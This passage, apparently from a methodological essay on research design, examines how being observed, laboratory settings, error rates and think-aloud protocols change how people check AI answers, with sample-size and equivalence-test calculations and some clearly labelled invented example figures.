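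The effect also fades quickly. Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that an auditor's presence raised hand cleaning about 2.5-fold in the nearest room, but the increase did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. In another study that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed, patients reported 13% better care when a researcher sat in on consultations, but the quality returned to its earlier level after 10 to 15 consultations, even though the researcher was still there. People may therefore be at their most careful during a verification study that lasts fifteen minutes.

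The size of the effect varies widely. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compares earlier studies that observed staff both openly and secretly. Before 2009, staff cleaned their hands 7 to 16 percentage points more often under open observation. After 2009, when a list of five occasions for hand cleaning became the standard, the gap was 30 to 34 points. Perhaps staff reacted more once they knew exactly what the observers were counting, although each range comes from only a handful of studies and the hospitals differed. If that explanation is right, the observer effect in a verification study will be larger when researchers tell people to "check the source of each answer" than when they ask only for verdicts.

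Cleaning one's hands and opening a source both take a few seconds and are easy to skip, usually without visible harm. But hand rub works even if the nurse is thinking about something else, while opening a source helps only if the person pays attention to its content. So the threefold increase in the hallways is better evidence about how often people would open a source than about how many errors they would catch.

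### A longer look

Colonoscopy is closer to error detection. A doctor withdraws a camera through the colon and looks for growths without knowing how many there are, if any. Doctors decide how long to look, and one who hurries may never find out what she missed. A person reading an AI's report for errors is in much the same position.

The Philippine Star's *Colonoscopy quality up during video recording* (2012) describes a study in which Rex and colleagues secretly recorded seven doctors, then told them they would be recorded for quality review and recorded them again. An expert graded 98 recordings without knowing which came from before the announcement. The average time spent inspecting the colon rose from 4.9 to 7.3 minutes, and the average grade rose from 2.9 to 3.8 out of 5. All seven doctors improved, and the two who had been quickest slowed down the most.

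This is a large change for experienced professionals who already had good reason to be careful. Rex and colleagues told the doctors that someone would review the quality of their work, so the effect may come more from expecting a review than from being filmed. The secret recordings also all came first, so something else could have changed in the meantime. The study did not establish whether the doctors found more growths.

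Later studies that counted growths had mixed results. Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues (2016) studied seven gastroenterologists at a Swiss university hospital in *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate*. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the researchers timed 355 procedures secretly and 203 openly. Once the doctors knew they were being timed, it reports, they took longer and found adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, in more patients.

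In *The impact of video recording colonoscopy on adenoma detection rates* (2012), doctors found at least one adenoma in 33.7% of patients before a hospital announced that it would record every procedure, and in 38.5% afterwards. With about 210 patients in each period, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 14. The doctors did find hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless, in significantly more patients (44.1%, up from 34.6%). Someone who checks an AI's report more thoroughly because she knows she is being recorded might likewise find more trivial faults, such as misspelled names, without clearly finding more of the serious ones.

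Unlike someone checking AI output, a doctor performing a colonoscopy has no ready-made answer to accept. Being recorded might change AI checking more than it changed the doctors' work, because people checking AI output can increase their effort more. But a patient's life may depend on the colonoscopy, and few AI answers matter that much.

### Worse in the laboratory

In the studies so far, people who knew they were being studied did the same or better. But these studies compared observed with unobserved work, and people in a laboratory are also not doing their real job. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory. The radiologists had already read some of these in the clinic, where they had to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. On average, they had done significantly better in the clinic,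 and they differed more from one another in the laboratory.

One explanation is that missed cancers and false alarms in the laboratory couldn't harm or frighten the women, who had received their results long before. The study didn't test this. A more mundane explanation is that the radiologists could use computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory, as Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography*.

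Soh and colleagues gave ten expert readers in Australia sets of 200 mammograms that each had read before in the clinic, and kept the available information as similar to the clinic as they could. The readers tended to do slightly better in the test than in the clinic, but the differences in sensitivity and specificity were not significant. When the test included the women's earlier images, readers agreed with their own clinical decisions almost as well as readers in another group agreed with themselves when they read the same set twice in the laboratory.

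However, the way Soh and colleagues picked the cases may explain the slight improvement. They aimed for ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which set the clinical detection rate for these cases at about 50%. Missed cancers were rare in practice, so the readers' usual rate was certainly higher. On a second reading, they would probably catch some of the ten they had missed and miss fewer of the ten they had caught, even if they were no more careful. So neither study gives a clear answer about mammography, but they do show that a laboratory doesn't reliably make people more careful than they are at work.

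A laboratory score may also be a poor guide to who checks well at work. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared how 27 American radiologists did in a test and in the clinic. Those who correctly cleared more healthy women in the test also tended to do so in the clinic, but there was no evidence that those who caught more cancers in the test caught more in the clinic.

People could check less in the laboratory because missing an error has smaller consequences there. Under the rule used earlier for hidden evidence, a person looks if the chance of an error (p) times her loss from missing it (L) exceeds the effort of looking, so lowering L reduces checking. Suppose looking takes 15 seconds. At work, a wrong number in a report might take her half an hour to correct later, so she should open the source if she thinks the chance of an error is above 0.8%. In a study that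 pays $15 an hour and a bonus of 25 cents per correct verdict, missing an error loses her one minute's pay, and the threshold rises to 25%. She would open nearly every source at work, but in the study she would open only those behind answers she already doubted.

People in studies try harder than people at work, often because they want to help or to look competent. Errors at work also often harm someone other than the person checking. An employee who drafts reports that nobody reads has less reason to check than a participant who can earn a bonus for accuracy.

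### What people do with AI answers when left alone

The hospital studies used secret observation, but no comparable study exists of people checking AI answers. The closest evidence is usage data, which show that people rarely open the sources.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. When there was a summary, people clicked on a link in it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

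Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's AI, from one week in January 2026. Automated classifiers searched each conversation for signs of 11 habits. Users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations and questioned the AI's reasoning in 15.8%. They checked facts less often when Claude produced something like a document or a piece of code (5.5%, against 9.2% in other conversations).

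| Setting | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, everyday searches | Visits to a page with an AI summary that led to a click on one of its sources | 1% |
| Anthropic, everyday conversations | Conversations in which the user checked facts | 8.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Answers with sources for which the person opened at least one | 25.8% |
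| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud sessions | The same | 63.8% |
| Warren and colleagues, online experiment | People who opened both documents for every claim | 64% |

This table doesn't measure how much more people check when they are in a study, because its rows count different things. The first two rows probably also miss a good deal of checking. Pew's researchers looked only at the next page a person visited, so they didn't count someone who first ran a second search to compare answers. They collected the summaries in April, after the searches, so a click on a source that had since disappeared from the summary would have counted as something else. They also recorded at most three sources for each summary. Anthropic's classifiers were given only the conversation, so they missed anyone who looked up a claim in another tab or already knew that it was true. However, the sample left out very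 short exchanges, in which people may check even less.

The people in Pew's sample had agreed to install an app that tracked their browsing, so they knew they were being recorded, as laboratory participants do. They still hardly ever opened a source, so knowing about the recording isn't enough to make people check as often as they do in the laboratory. Either a tracking app that runs for weeks has little effect on checking, or people would open even fewer sources without it, and Pew's data don't show which.

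Several other differences could explain most of the gap:

- **Stakes.** Much of what people search for hardly matters. Someone who wants to know an actor's age loses nothing if the summary is a year out. In other cases, such as a drug dose, far more depends on the answer than in any experiment.
- **Time.** A participant has set aside fifteen minutes or an hour for the study, and checking is what that time is for. At work, the minutes she spends on a source come out of something else.
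- **Choice of task.** People decide for themselves what to ask an AI, and may keep the questions they don't trust it with for another method. Participants have to judge whatever the researchers give them.
- **Knowledge of the topic.** Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people could answer. Someone who asks about her own field can often spot a wrong answer without opening anything, so she may open fewer sources and still catch more errors.

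The choice of task alone could explain the gap between 1% and 25.8%. Suppose one search in 25 resembles the questions in Kim's online experiment, in that the person doesn't know the answer and wants to get it right. If people opened a source for 25.8% of those searches and none of the others, the overall rate would be about 1%, even though they checked as often as in the experiment on comparable questions.

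### Thirty errors or two

Experiments can also contain far more errors than people usually meet when they ask a current model simple questions in routine use. About 30% of the AI answers were wrong in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, and half were wrong in Kim's online experiment. Frequent errors let researchers recruit fewer people. To observe 300 encounters with an error, they need ten people if each sees 30 errors, but 150 if each sees two.

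Mammography has the same problem. Soh and colleagues report that about seven in 1,000 women who attend screening have breast cancer. At that rate, 200 ordinary mammograms would contain one or two cases, but their test sets contained about 20.

In experiments on visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This seems to be largely because people become less willing to say a target is there. An example with invented figures shows why this is natural. Suppose a woman checks 100 AI answers, 30 of them wrong. She catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 20% of the correct answers. Then she checks another 100 answers, only two of them wrong. She could go on as before, or she could become more reluctant to flag anything, with the same ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones (d′ of about 1.7).

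| Per 100 answers (invented figures) | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 errors | 24 | 6 | 14 | 63% | 80% |
| 2 errors, same habits | 1.6 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 8% | 80% |
| 2 errors, more reluctant | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 17% | 94% |

If she keeps her old habits, more than nine in ten of the answers she flags will now be correct. After a few dozen such false alarms, most people would start to flag fewer answers. Once she does, she catches 52% of errors instead of 80%, while her overall accuracy rises from 80% to 94%. Her accuracy would be 98% if she accepted every answer without reading it. A study that seeded 30 errors would therefore overestimate the share of errors she catches at work, even if being observed did not affect her.

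Frequent errors can also make people check more from early on. If 30% of answers are wrong, the chance that at least one of the first five is wrong is 83%. If 2% are wrong, the chance is 10%. A participant who notices an error among the first five answers will probably read the sixth with more suspicion, and researchers could easily mistake this for the effect of a moderator or a camera.

It is unclear how far the visual-search results apply to AI output. In those experiments, people look at a picture and quickly decide whether something is in it, while someone checking an AI's answer can also decide whether to look at the evidence at all. By the rule above, rare errors should make people less likely to look at the evidence too, because they lower p. High stakes may then partly offset a low error rate. In the example with the 25-cent bonus, an error rate of 30% would justify opening every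 source, but a rate of 2% would justify opening none.

### The part that observation explains

A difference between laboratory and workplace is an observer effect only to the extent that it comes from people knowing they are being observed. The studies of hallway dispensers and secretly recorded colonoscopies come close to isolating this effect, because the same staff did the same work before and after. Comparing the usage data with the experiments on AI answers doesn't isolate it, because they involve different people, questions, interfaces and error rates.

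With the right groups, researchers could split the gap into parts. The figures here are invented:

| Setting | Opens a source | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| At work, unaware of any study | 5% | – |
| At work, aware of being observed | 9% | 4 points |
| In the laboratory, with the same kinds of question and as few errors as at work | 14% | 5 points |
| In the laboratory, with unfamiliar questions and 30% errors | 26% | 12 points |

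Only the first 4 of the 21 points are clearly an observer effect. The next 5 could include more of it, since observation may matter more in a room where there is little else to do. But they also include the effects of volunteering, giving consent, receiving instructions and being paid. McCambridge and colleagues suggest calling all such influences, from recruitment onwards, "research participation effects". The last 12 points come from the material, and a researcher could remove them without changing how anyone is observed.

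Nobody has compared the conditions in the first two rows of this table for AI output, so we can't yet attribute any of the gap between 1% and 25.8% to an observer effect.

Even equal rates of checking in the laboratory and at work would not rule out an observer effect. Suppose being observed in the laboratory raised the share of sources people opened by ten percentage points, and the lack of consequences there lowered it by ten. The two rates would match only because these effects cancelled out, and they could differ if a researcher raised the bonus or turned off the camera.

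## How can a study measure and limit the effect of its own instruments?

Suppose researchers want to know whether a warning, "This answer may contain mistakes", helps people catch an AI's errors, and they also want to hear what people are thinking. They randomly assign people to see the warning or not, and to think aloud or work in silence. The same moderator sits with everyone, so speech is the only difference between the silent groups and the others. The table gives invented detection rates for the four groups:

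| | No warning | Warning | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Thinking aloud | 55% | 58% | +3 points |
| Effect of thinking aloud | +15 points | +8 points | −7 points |

Thinking aloud raises the level of checking by 15 points without the warning and by 8 points with it. It also distorts the effect the researchers want to measure. The warning adds 10 points when people work silently but only 3 when they think aloud, a distortion of 3 − 10 = −7 points. If everyone had thought aloud, the researchers would have overestimated how many errors people catch and concluded that the warning hardly works.

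This pattern is invented but plausible. French and colleagues warn that a measurement can work the same way as the treatment, for example when a weight-loss trial promotes a weight diary and also has everyone weigh themselves regularly. If thinking aloud and the warning both make people more alert, people who are already thinking aloud have less to gain from the warning.

### How many people it takes

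Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and recruit enough people for an 80% chance of finding one that does (80% power). Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a general formula for the number of people per group. For two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, it becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

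The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for a 5% significance level and 80% power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. If each person judges one wrong answer, detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.1² ≈ 385 people per group. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 388. Detecting the warning's effect in silence, 40% against 50%, also takes 385 people per group.

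The distortion depends on all four rates, so the formula for each of the four groups is:

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25 + 0.2475 + 0.2436) / 0.07² ≈ 1,570

This requires about four times as many people per group. Using four uncertain rates instead of two doubles the number, and trying to detect an effect of seven percentage points instead of ten doubles it again.

The required sample could easily be larger. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the estimate of this kind of distortion, which statisticians call an interaction, has twice the standard error of an estimated average effect. If the distortion is also half as large as the average effect, detecting it takes 4² = 16 times as many people. In the example, the distortion is slightly larger than the warning's average effect of 6.5 points. If it were half the size of that effect, each group would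 need about 7,300 people.

*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* adds that an interaction's expected size depends on its shape. If thinking aloud eliminated the warning's effect, a study would need about 770 people per group to detect the distortion. If it only halved the effect, the study would need about 3,070 per group.

Researchers can recruit fewer people by giving each person several errors to find. Ten judgements by one person are worth less than ten by different people, because a careful person tends to catch most errors and a careless person tends to miss them. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction for students taught in the same group, and it also works for judgements by the same person. With m errors per person and a correlation of ρ between one person's judgements, the number of people becomes:

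people per group = n × [1 + ρ(m − 1)] / m

With ten errors per person and a correlation of 0.2, the term in brackets is 2.8, and the study needs about 440 people per group to detect the distortion.

| What the researchers want to detect | Size | People per group, one error each | People per group, ten errors each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the warning in silence | 10 points | 385 | 108 |
| Effect of the warning when thinking aloud | 3 points | 4,280 | 1,200 |
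| Effect of thinking aloud without the warning | 15 points | 170 | 48 |
| Effect of thinking aloud with the warning | 8 points | 610 | 170 |
| Distortion of the warning's effect | 7 points | 1,570 | 440 |

If everyone thinks aloud, the researchers need about eleven times as many people to detect that the warning works at all.

The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and researchers should estimate it in a pilot. *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development* uses 0.57 for 13 repeated measurements of each child. At that value, detecting the distortion would take about 960 people per group. People's error detection is probably less consistent than children's weight, but researchers shouldn't assume so. Showing each person more errors reduces the required sample by less and less, and with a correlation of 0.2 the sample can't fall below about 314 people per group.

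The ten items must all be wrong answers, because a correct answer contains no error to detect. Each person has to judge about 33 answers if 30% are wrong, but 500 if only 2% are wrong, as might happen at work. The design that makes reactivity practical to measure therefore also makes errors unusually common.

Researchers could recruit fewer participants by having each person work both silently and aloud, since each person would then serve as their own comparison. But habits picked up while talking may carry over into the silent tasks. Having half the participants start in silence balances out simple practice effects, but not a habit that carries over in only one direction.

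### Why a non-significant difference is weak evidence

Think-aloud studies often have around 16 people per group. If each of them judges ten wrong answers, a group produces 160 judgements, which are worth about 57 independent ones after dividing by 2.8. With detection rates near 50%, the smallest difference that such a study has an 80% chance of detecting is:

2.8 × √[(0.25 + 0.25) / 57] ≈ 0.26

In the invented study, a comparison between groups of 16 would miss the true 15-percentage-point effect of thinking aloud about 63% of the time, and the 8-point effect about 86% of the time. A researcher who found no significant difference would therefore learn very little about whether thinking aloud matters.

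Psychologists often misinterpret non-significant results as showing no effect. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding made this mistake.

The trick-question experiment by Byrd and colleagues is a mild example. They preregistered the prediction that thinking aloud would not significantly hinder performance, which a study with fewer people is more likely to confirm. They correctly wrote in their results that they "did not detect an interference effect", but in the heading of that paragraph they wrote that thinking aloud did not affect performance.

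### Showing that an effect is small enough to ignore

Researchers who want to show that an instrument is nearly harmless need an equivalence test, which shows whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen margin. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe a simple version at the 5% level, which checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. They also offer a free online calculator that can compare proportions.

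Suppose the researchers choose a margin of five percentage points and find that people who think aloud detect two points more errors than silent people. With ten errors per person and the same correlation as before, the conclusion depends on the number of people:

| People per group | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −13 to +17 points | Unclear |
| 500 | −0.8 to +4.8 points | Too small to matter |
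| 2,000 | +0.6 to +3.4 points | Real, but too small to matter |

The difference is not significant with 16 or 500 people per group, but only the study with 500 gives any reason to call thinking aloud harmless. With 2,000 per group, the difference is significant but still within the margin.

The margin needs a justification, and Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision. In the warning study, a five-point margin would be generous because it is half the effect the researchers hope to find. A study comparing two interfaces that differ by three points would need a much narrower margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance, since researchers who choose it afterwards can always find one that their data satisfy.

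Narrow margins require large samples. Even if thinking aloud had no effect on detection, the researchers would need about 480 people per group, with ten errors each, for an 80% chance of showing that its effect is within five points. To show that thinking aloud changes the warning's effect by less than five points, they would need about 940 people in each of the four groups.

Godfroid and Spino added equivalence tests to the traditional tests of difference. Advanced learners of English read short texts that contained invented words. While reading, 28 thought aloud, 28 had their eye movements tracked and 46 read silently. Neither method affected how well they understood the texts. However, those who thought aloud were slightly better at recognizing the invented words afterwards, and the results for eye tracking were mixed.

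The outcomes differed even though the same people read the same texts, so a study that tested only comprehension would have missed the effect on word recognition. The groups were also too small to rule out modest effects. By the usual calculation, comparing 28 people with 46 can rule out only effects larger than about 0.4 standard deviations, even if the two averages are identical. The analysis is a good model for a verification study, but a verification study would need larger groups to rule out smaller effects.

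### Keeping the instrument away from the main result

Most research groups can't recruit 1,760 people to measure a distortion, but they can often avoid it. In the example, the researchers could estimate the warning's effect from two silent groups of 108 people and ask another 20 people to think aloud. French and colleagues similarly suggest giving measures of how a treatment works to only some of the participants. The people thinking aloud may check more carefully than the silent ones, so their remarks can suggest why people miss errors but can't establish why the silent people missed theirs.

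A silent arm is still worth including if researchers want to report how many errors people catch while thinking aloud, or if they compare interfaces using only people who think aloud. French and colleagues list features of health trials that suggest a higher risk of bias from measurement, including educated participants, a short study, a laboratory setting, a burdensome measurement and an outcome with a strong social norm. A session in which students think aloud while checking an AI's answers could have all five. If a full comparison is too expensive, researchers can add a small silent arm to a larger study. Its result will be imprecise on its own, but others can later pool it with similar results.

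The silent and think-aloud groups should differ only in whether participants speak their thoughts. Byrd and colleagues handled this well by having both groups stay at the researcher's table until they finished. Both groups should also get the same practice items, or the think-aloud group will start with more experience of the task.

Neutral instructions take almost no effort to use. The researcher asks people to say whatever comes to mind, reminds them only to keep talking, and saves every question about reasons for the end. The study loses some material because people will leave many decisions unexplained. A few minutes of practice help people get used to talking. But Byrd and colleagues had people practise by reading out a sentence and a number, which tests the microphone but does little to prepare people to voice their thoughts. Practising on AI answers is closer to the real task, but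 if the researcher points out an error that someone missed, doing so warns them to look for more.

### Asking afterwards

Researchers can also let people work in silence and then collect retrospective reports, replaying a recording to help them remember. *Eye Tracking in Retrospective Think-Aloud Usability Testing* lists lower reactivity as an advantage of this method and cites a usability study that found that talking during the task could harm performance.

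*Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* goes further, stating that retrospective reports do not cause reactivity at all. That claim is too strong, given the changes in accuracy that Russo and colleagues found. The interview can affect the verdicts unless it comes after the last one and people did not know beforehand that they would have to account for their answers. The consent form can mention a conversation at the end without saying what it will cover.

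The main drawbacks of replaying a session are the time it takes and how much people forget. Replaying a half-hour session takes at least another half-hour, so researchers usually have to pick a few moments to replay. If they pick only the errors a person missed, she will soon realize that something was wrong with those answers and may invent a reason for accepting them. It is better to mix in correct answers and errors she caught, and to reveal which were which only at the end.

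Asking people for their thoughts after every item would reduce forgetting, but they would come to expect the question. It may also produce less detail than thinking aloud. In the study of second-language reading, ten students filled gaps in a text and reported their thoughts right after each choice, while nine others thought aloud. The immediate reports contained less information about how students reached their answers.

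A screen recording is probably a safer memory aid than a recording of eye movements. Of the 17 students whose eyes were tracked in that study, 13 said the tracking affected them negatively, though most described the effect as small or temporary. One tried not to look at any word for too long or look away from the screen to think, both of which someone might need to do when checking an AI's answer.

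### Fewer ratings and quieter logs

Researchers who need confidence ratings can ask for them after a random third of the answers. This reduces interruptions, but comparing rated with unrated answers doesn't show whether ratings change how carefully people check, because they may expect a rating after any answer.

Randomly varying when the ratings begin would work better. Half the participants could rate their confidence from the first answer, and the others only from the sixth, without knowing in advance that ratings are coming. Researchers can then use the first five verdicts to compare people who give ratings with people who have never been asked for one. However, collecting fewer ratings makes the measure of confidence less precise. With a third as many ratings, the standard error of an average rating can be up to 1.7 times as large.

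A background log does not interrupt people, but they must agree to it. French and colleagues describe research in which people wore sealed pedometers described to them as "posture monitors". The wearers did not walk more, unlike people who could read their step counts. But French and colleagues say that researchers who withhold information need ethical approval and a strong scientific reason, and should withhold as little as possible for as short a time as possible.

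A verification study can usually avoid deception. The consent form can say truthfully that the software records clicks and the pages people open, without adding that the researchers will count opened sources. The screen shouldn't display a running count. The log then has little effect on how people behave, but it can't show whether anyone read the source, and it misses searches on other devices. If logging runs for several days, researchers can also plan to exclude the first day or two, when reactions to some measurements are strongest.

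### Hinting on purpose

People may also check AI output differently because they have guessed what the researchers want. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose measuring this influence by telling some participants that the researchers expect them to do more of something than they normally would, and telling others that the researchers expect them to do less. If the unspoken pressure in the study is weaker than these hints, people's natural behaviour lies between the two results.

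In the warning study, the hints might produce these detection rates among silent people:

| Invented figures | Told to expect less checking | No hint | Told to expect more checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 38% | 40% | 43% |
| Warning | 47% | 50% | 53% |

Within these limits, the warning's effect ranges from 47 − 43 = 4 points to 53 − 38 = 15 points. The researchers could then say that participants' wish to please them probably doesn't explain the whole benefit of the warning. They would still have to allow for chance, which would widen the range.

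In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, de Quidt and colleagues tested how hints about what the researchers wanted affected behaviour in 11 standard tasks, mostly economic games. When the researchers simply stated what they expected, people given opposite hints differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average. When the researchers said that people would be doing them a favour, the difference rose to 0.6. Only about 5% of people did the opposite of what the researchers asked, which matters because the method assumes that most people comply.

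More recent work also suggests that this kind of pressure is usually weak. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* tested explicit hints on 2,254 people and found no effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude in their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, that good design is normally enough and that hints are useful when doubts remain. But much of this evidence comes from people working alone online, without a moderator.

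Using hints requires extra participants, though de Quidt and colleagues got similar results by repeating a few tasks with a hint at the end of the session. A verification study would need new AI answers for the repeated tasks, because people who have already found an error can't find it again. The method also has a flaw specific to studies of checking, because telling people that the researchers expect more checking may suggest that the answers contain many errors. People might then check more because of that information rather than to please the researchers. Hints also measure only the pressure to comply, not whether talking distracts people or helps them remember what they read.

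### Recording hundreds of people

Researchers used to keep think-aloud studies small mainly because someone had to transcribe and code the recordings. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues automated most of this work. Their 700 online participants used basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Those thinking aloud read a short instruction to say everything that went through their minds, then solved two easy practice problems. Software monitored their speech and could prompt them every 20 seconds if they were too quiet.

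A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned each transcript into a diagram of the steps the person had considered. Coding 4,947 attempts this way took less than two hours and cost $74. Two of the researchers each needed more than eight hours to code 50 attempts, and at that pace the full set would have taken 816 hours. The model agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with each other, but Wurgaft and colleagues considered its diagrams close enough to analyse. Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

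People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, and people who worked silently solved 53% of them (p = .067). Thinking aloud also made people slower, at 125 seconds per problem instead of 118. The same problems were hard in both conditions, which is some evidence that talking didn't change how people approached them. Researchers studying verification could similarly check whether people who think aloud miss the same errors as people who work silently.

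Although the study had 700 participants, its test of reactivity was fairly small. The silent group had only 60 people, who worked on three of the 20 problem sets, and 96 people thought aloud on the same three. If all 700 had worked on the same problems and half had been silent, the standard error would have been less than half as large. The uneven split made sense for Wurgaft and colleagues, who mainly wanted to study reasoning, but a study of reactivity should divide people about equally.

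Working without a moderator also left some recordings unusable. The researchers dropped 1,240 of 6,400 attempts, about 19%, because the recording contained nothing relevant to the task. Exclusions like this can bias a comparison with a silent group, because the same rule can't be applied to people who weren't asked to speak. If people fall silent when they are stuck, dropping those attempts makes thinking aloud look better than it is. A verification study should therefore compare the verdicts of everyone assigned to each group, including those who hardly spoke.

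At these prices, a funded project could afford the warning study. Paying 440 people in each of four groups about $7 each, as in the number puzzles, would cost about $12,000 before platform fees, if judging 33 answers took no longer than the puzzles did. The 880 people thinking aloud would produce about 29,000 recorded judgements. Coding these would cost about $430 at the same rate, while coding them by hand would take roughly 4,800 hours.

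Coding remarks about AI answers may be harder, however. Software could check the arithmetic in the puzzle diagrams and send mistakes back to the model for correction, but it can't check whether "hm, 412" expresses doubt. Two people should code a random sample from every group, because if the model recognizes doubts more readily when people mention the warning, the warning will look more effective than it is. The test of reactivity uses only verdicts, so it doesn't depend on this coding.

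### What to report

A paper on how people check AI output should report:

- The exact instructions, practice items, reminders and questions, and when people received them.
- Who could see or hear the participants, and what the participants knew about the recording and the purpose of the study.
- How many answers were wrong, and whether people knew that some would be.
- Detection and false alarm rates for every group, with confidence intervals, as well as the time people took and how often they opened sources.
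- How many people and answers the researchers excluded from each group, and why.
- The largest effect of the instrument that the researchers were willing to ignore, why they chose it before collecting the data, and whether the results rule out anything larger.
- If there was no silent group, a plain statement in the abstract that the detection rate comes from people who were thinking aloud.
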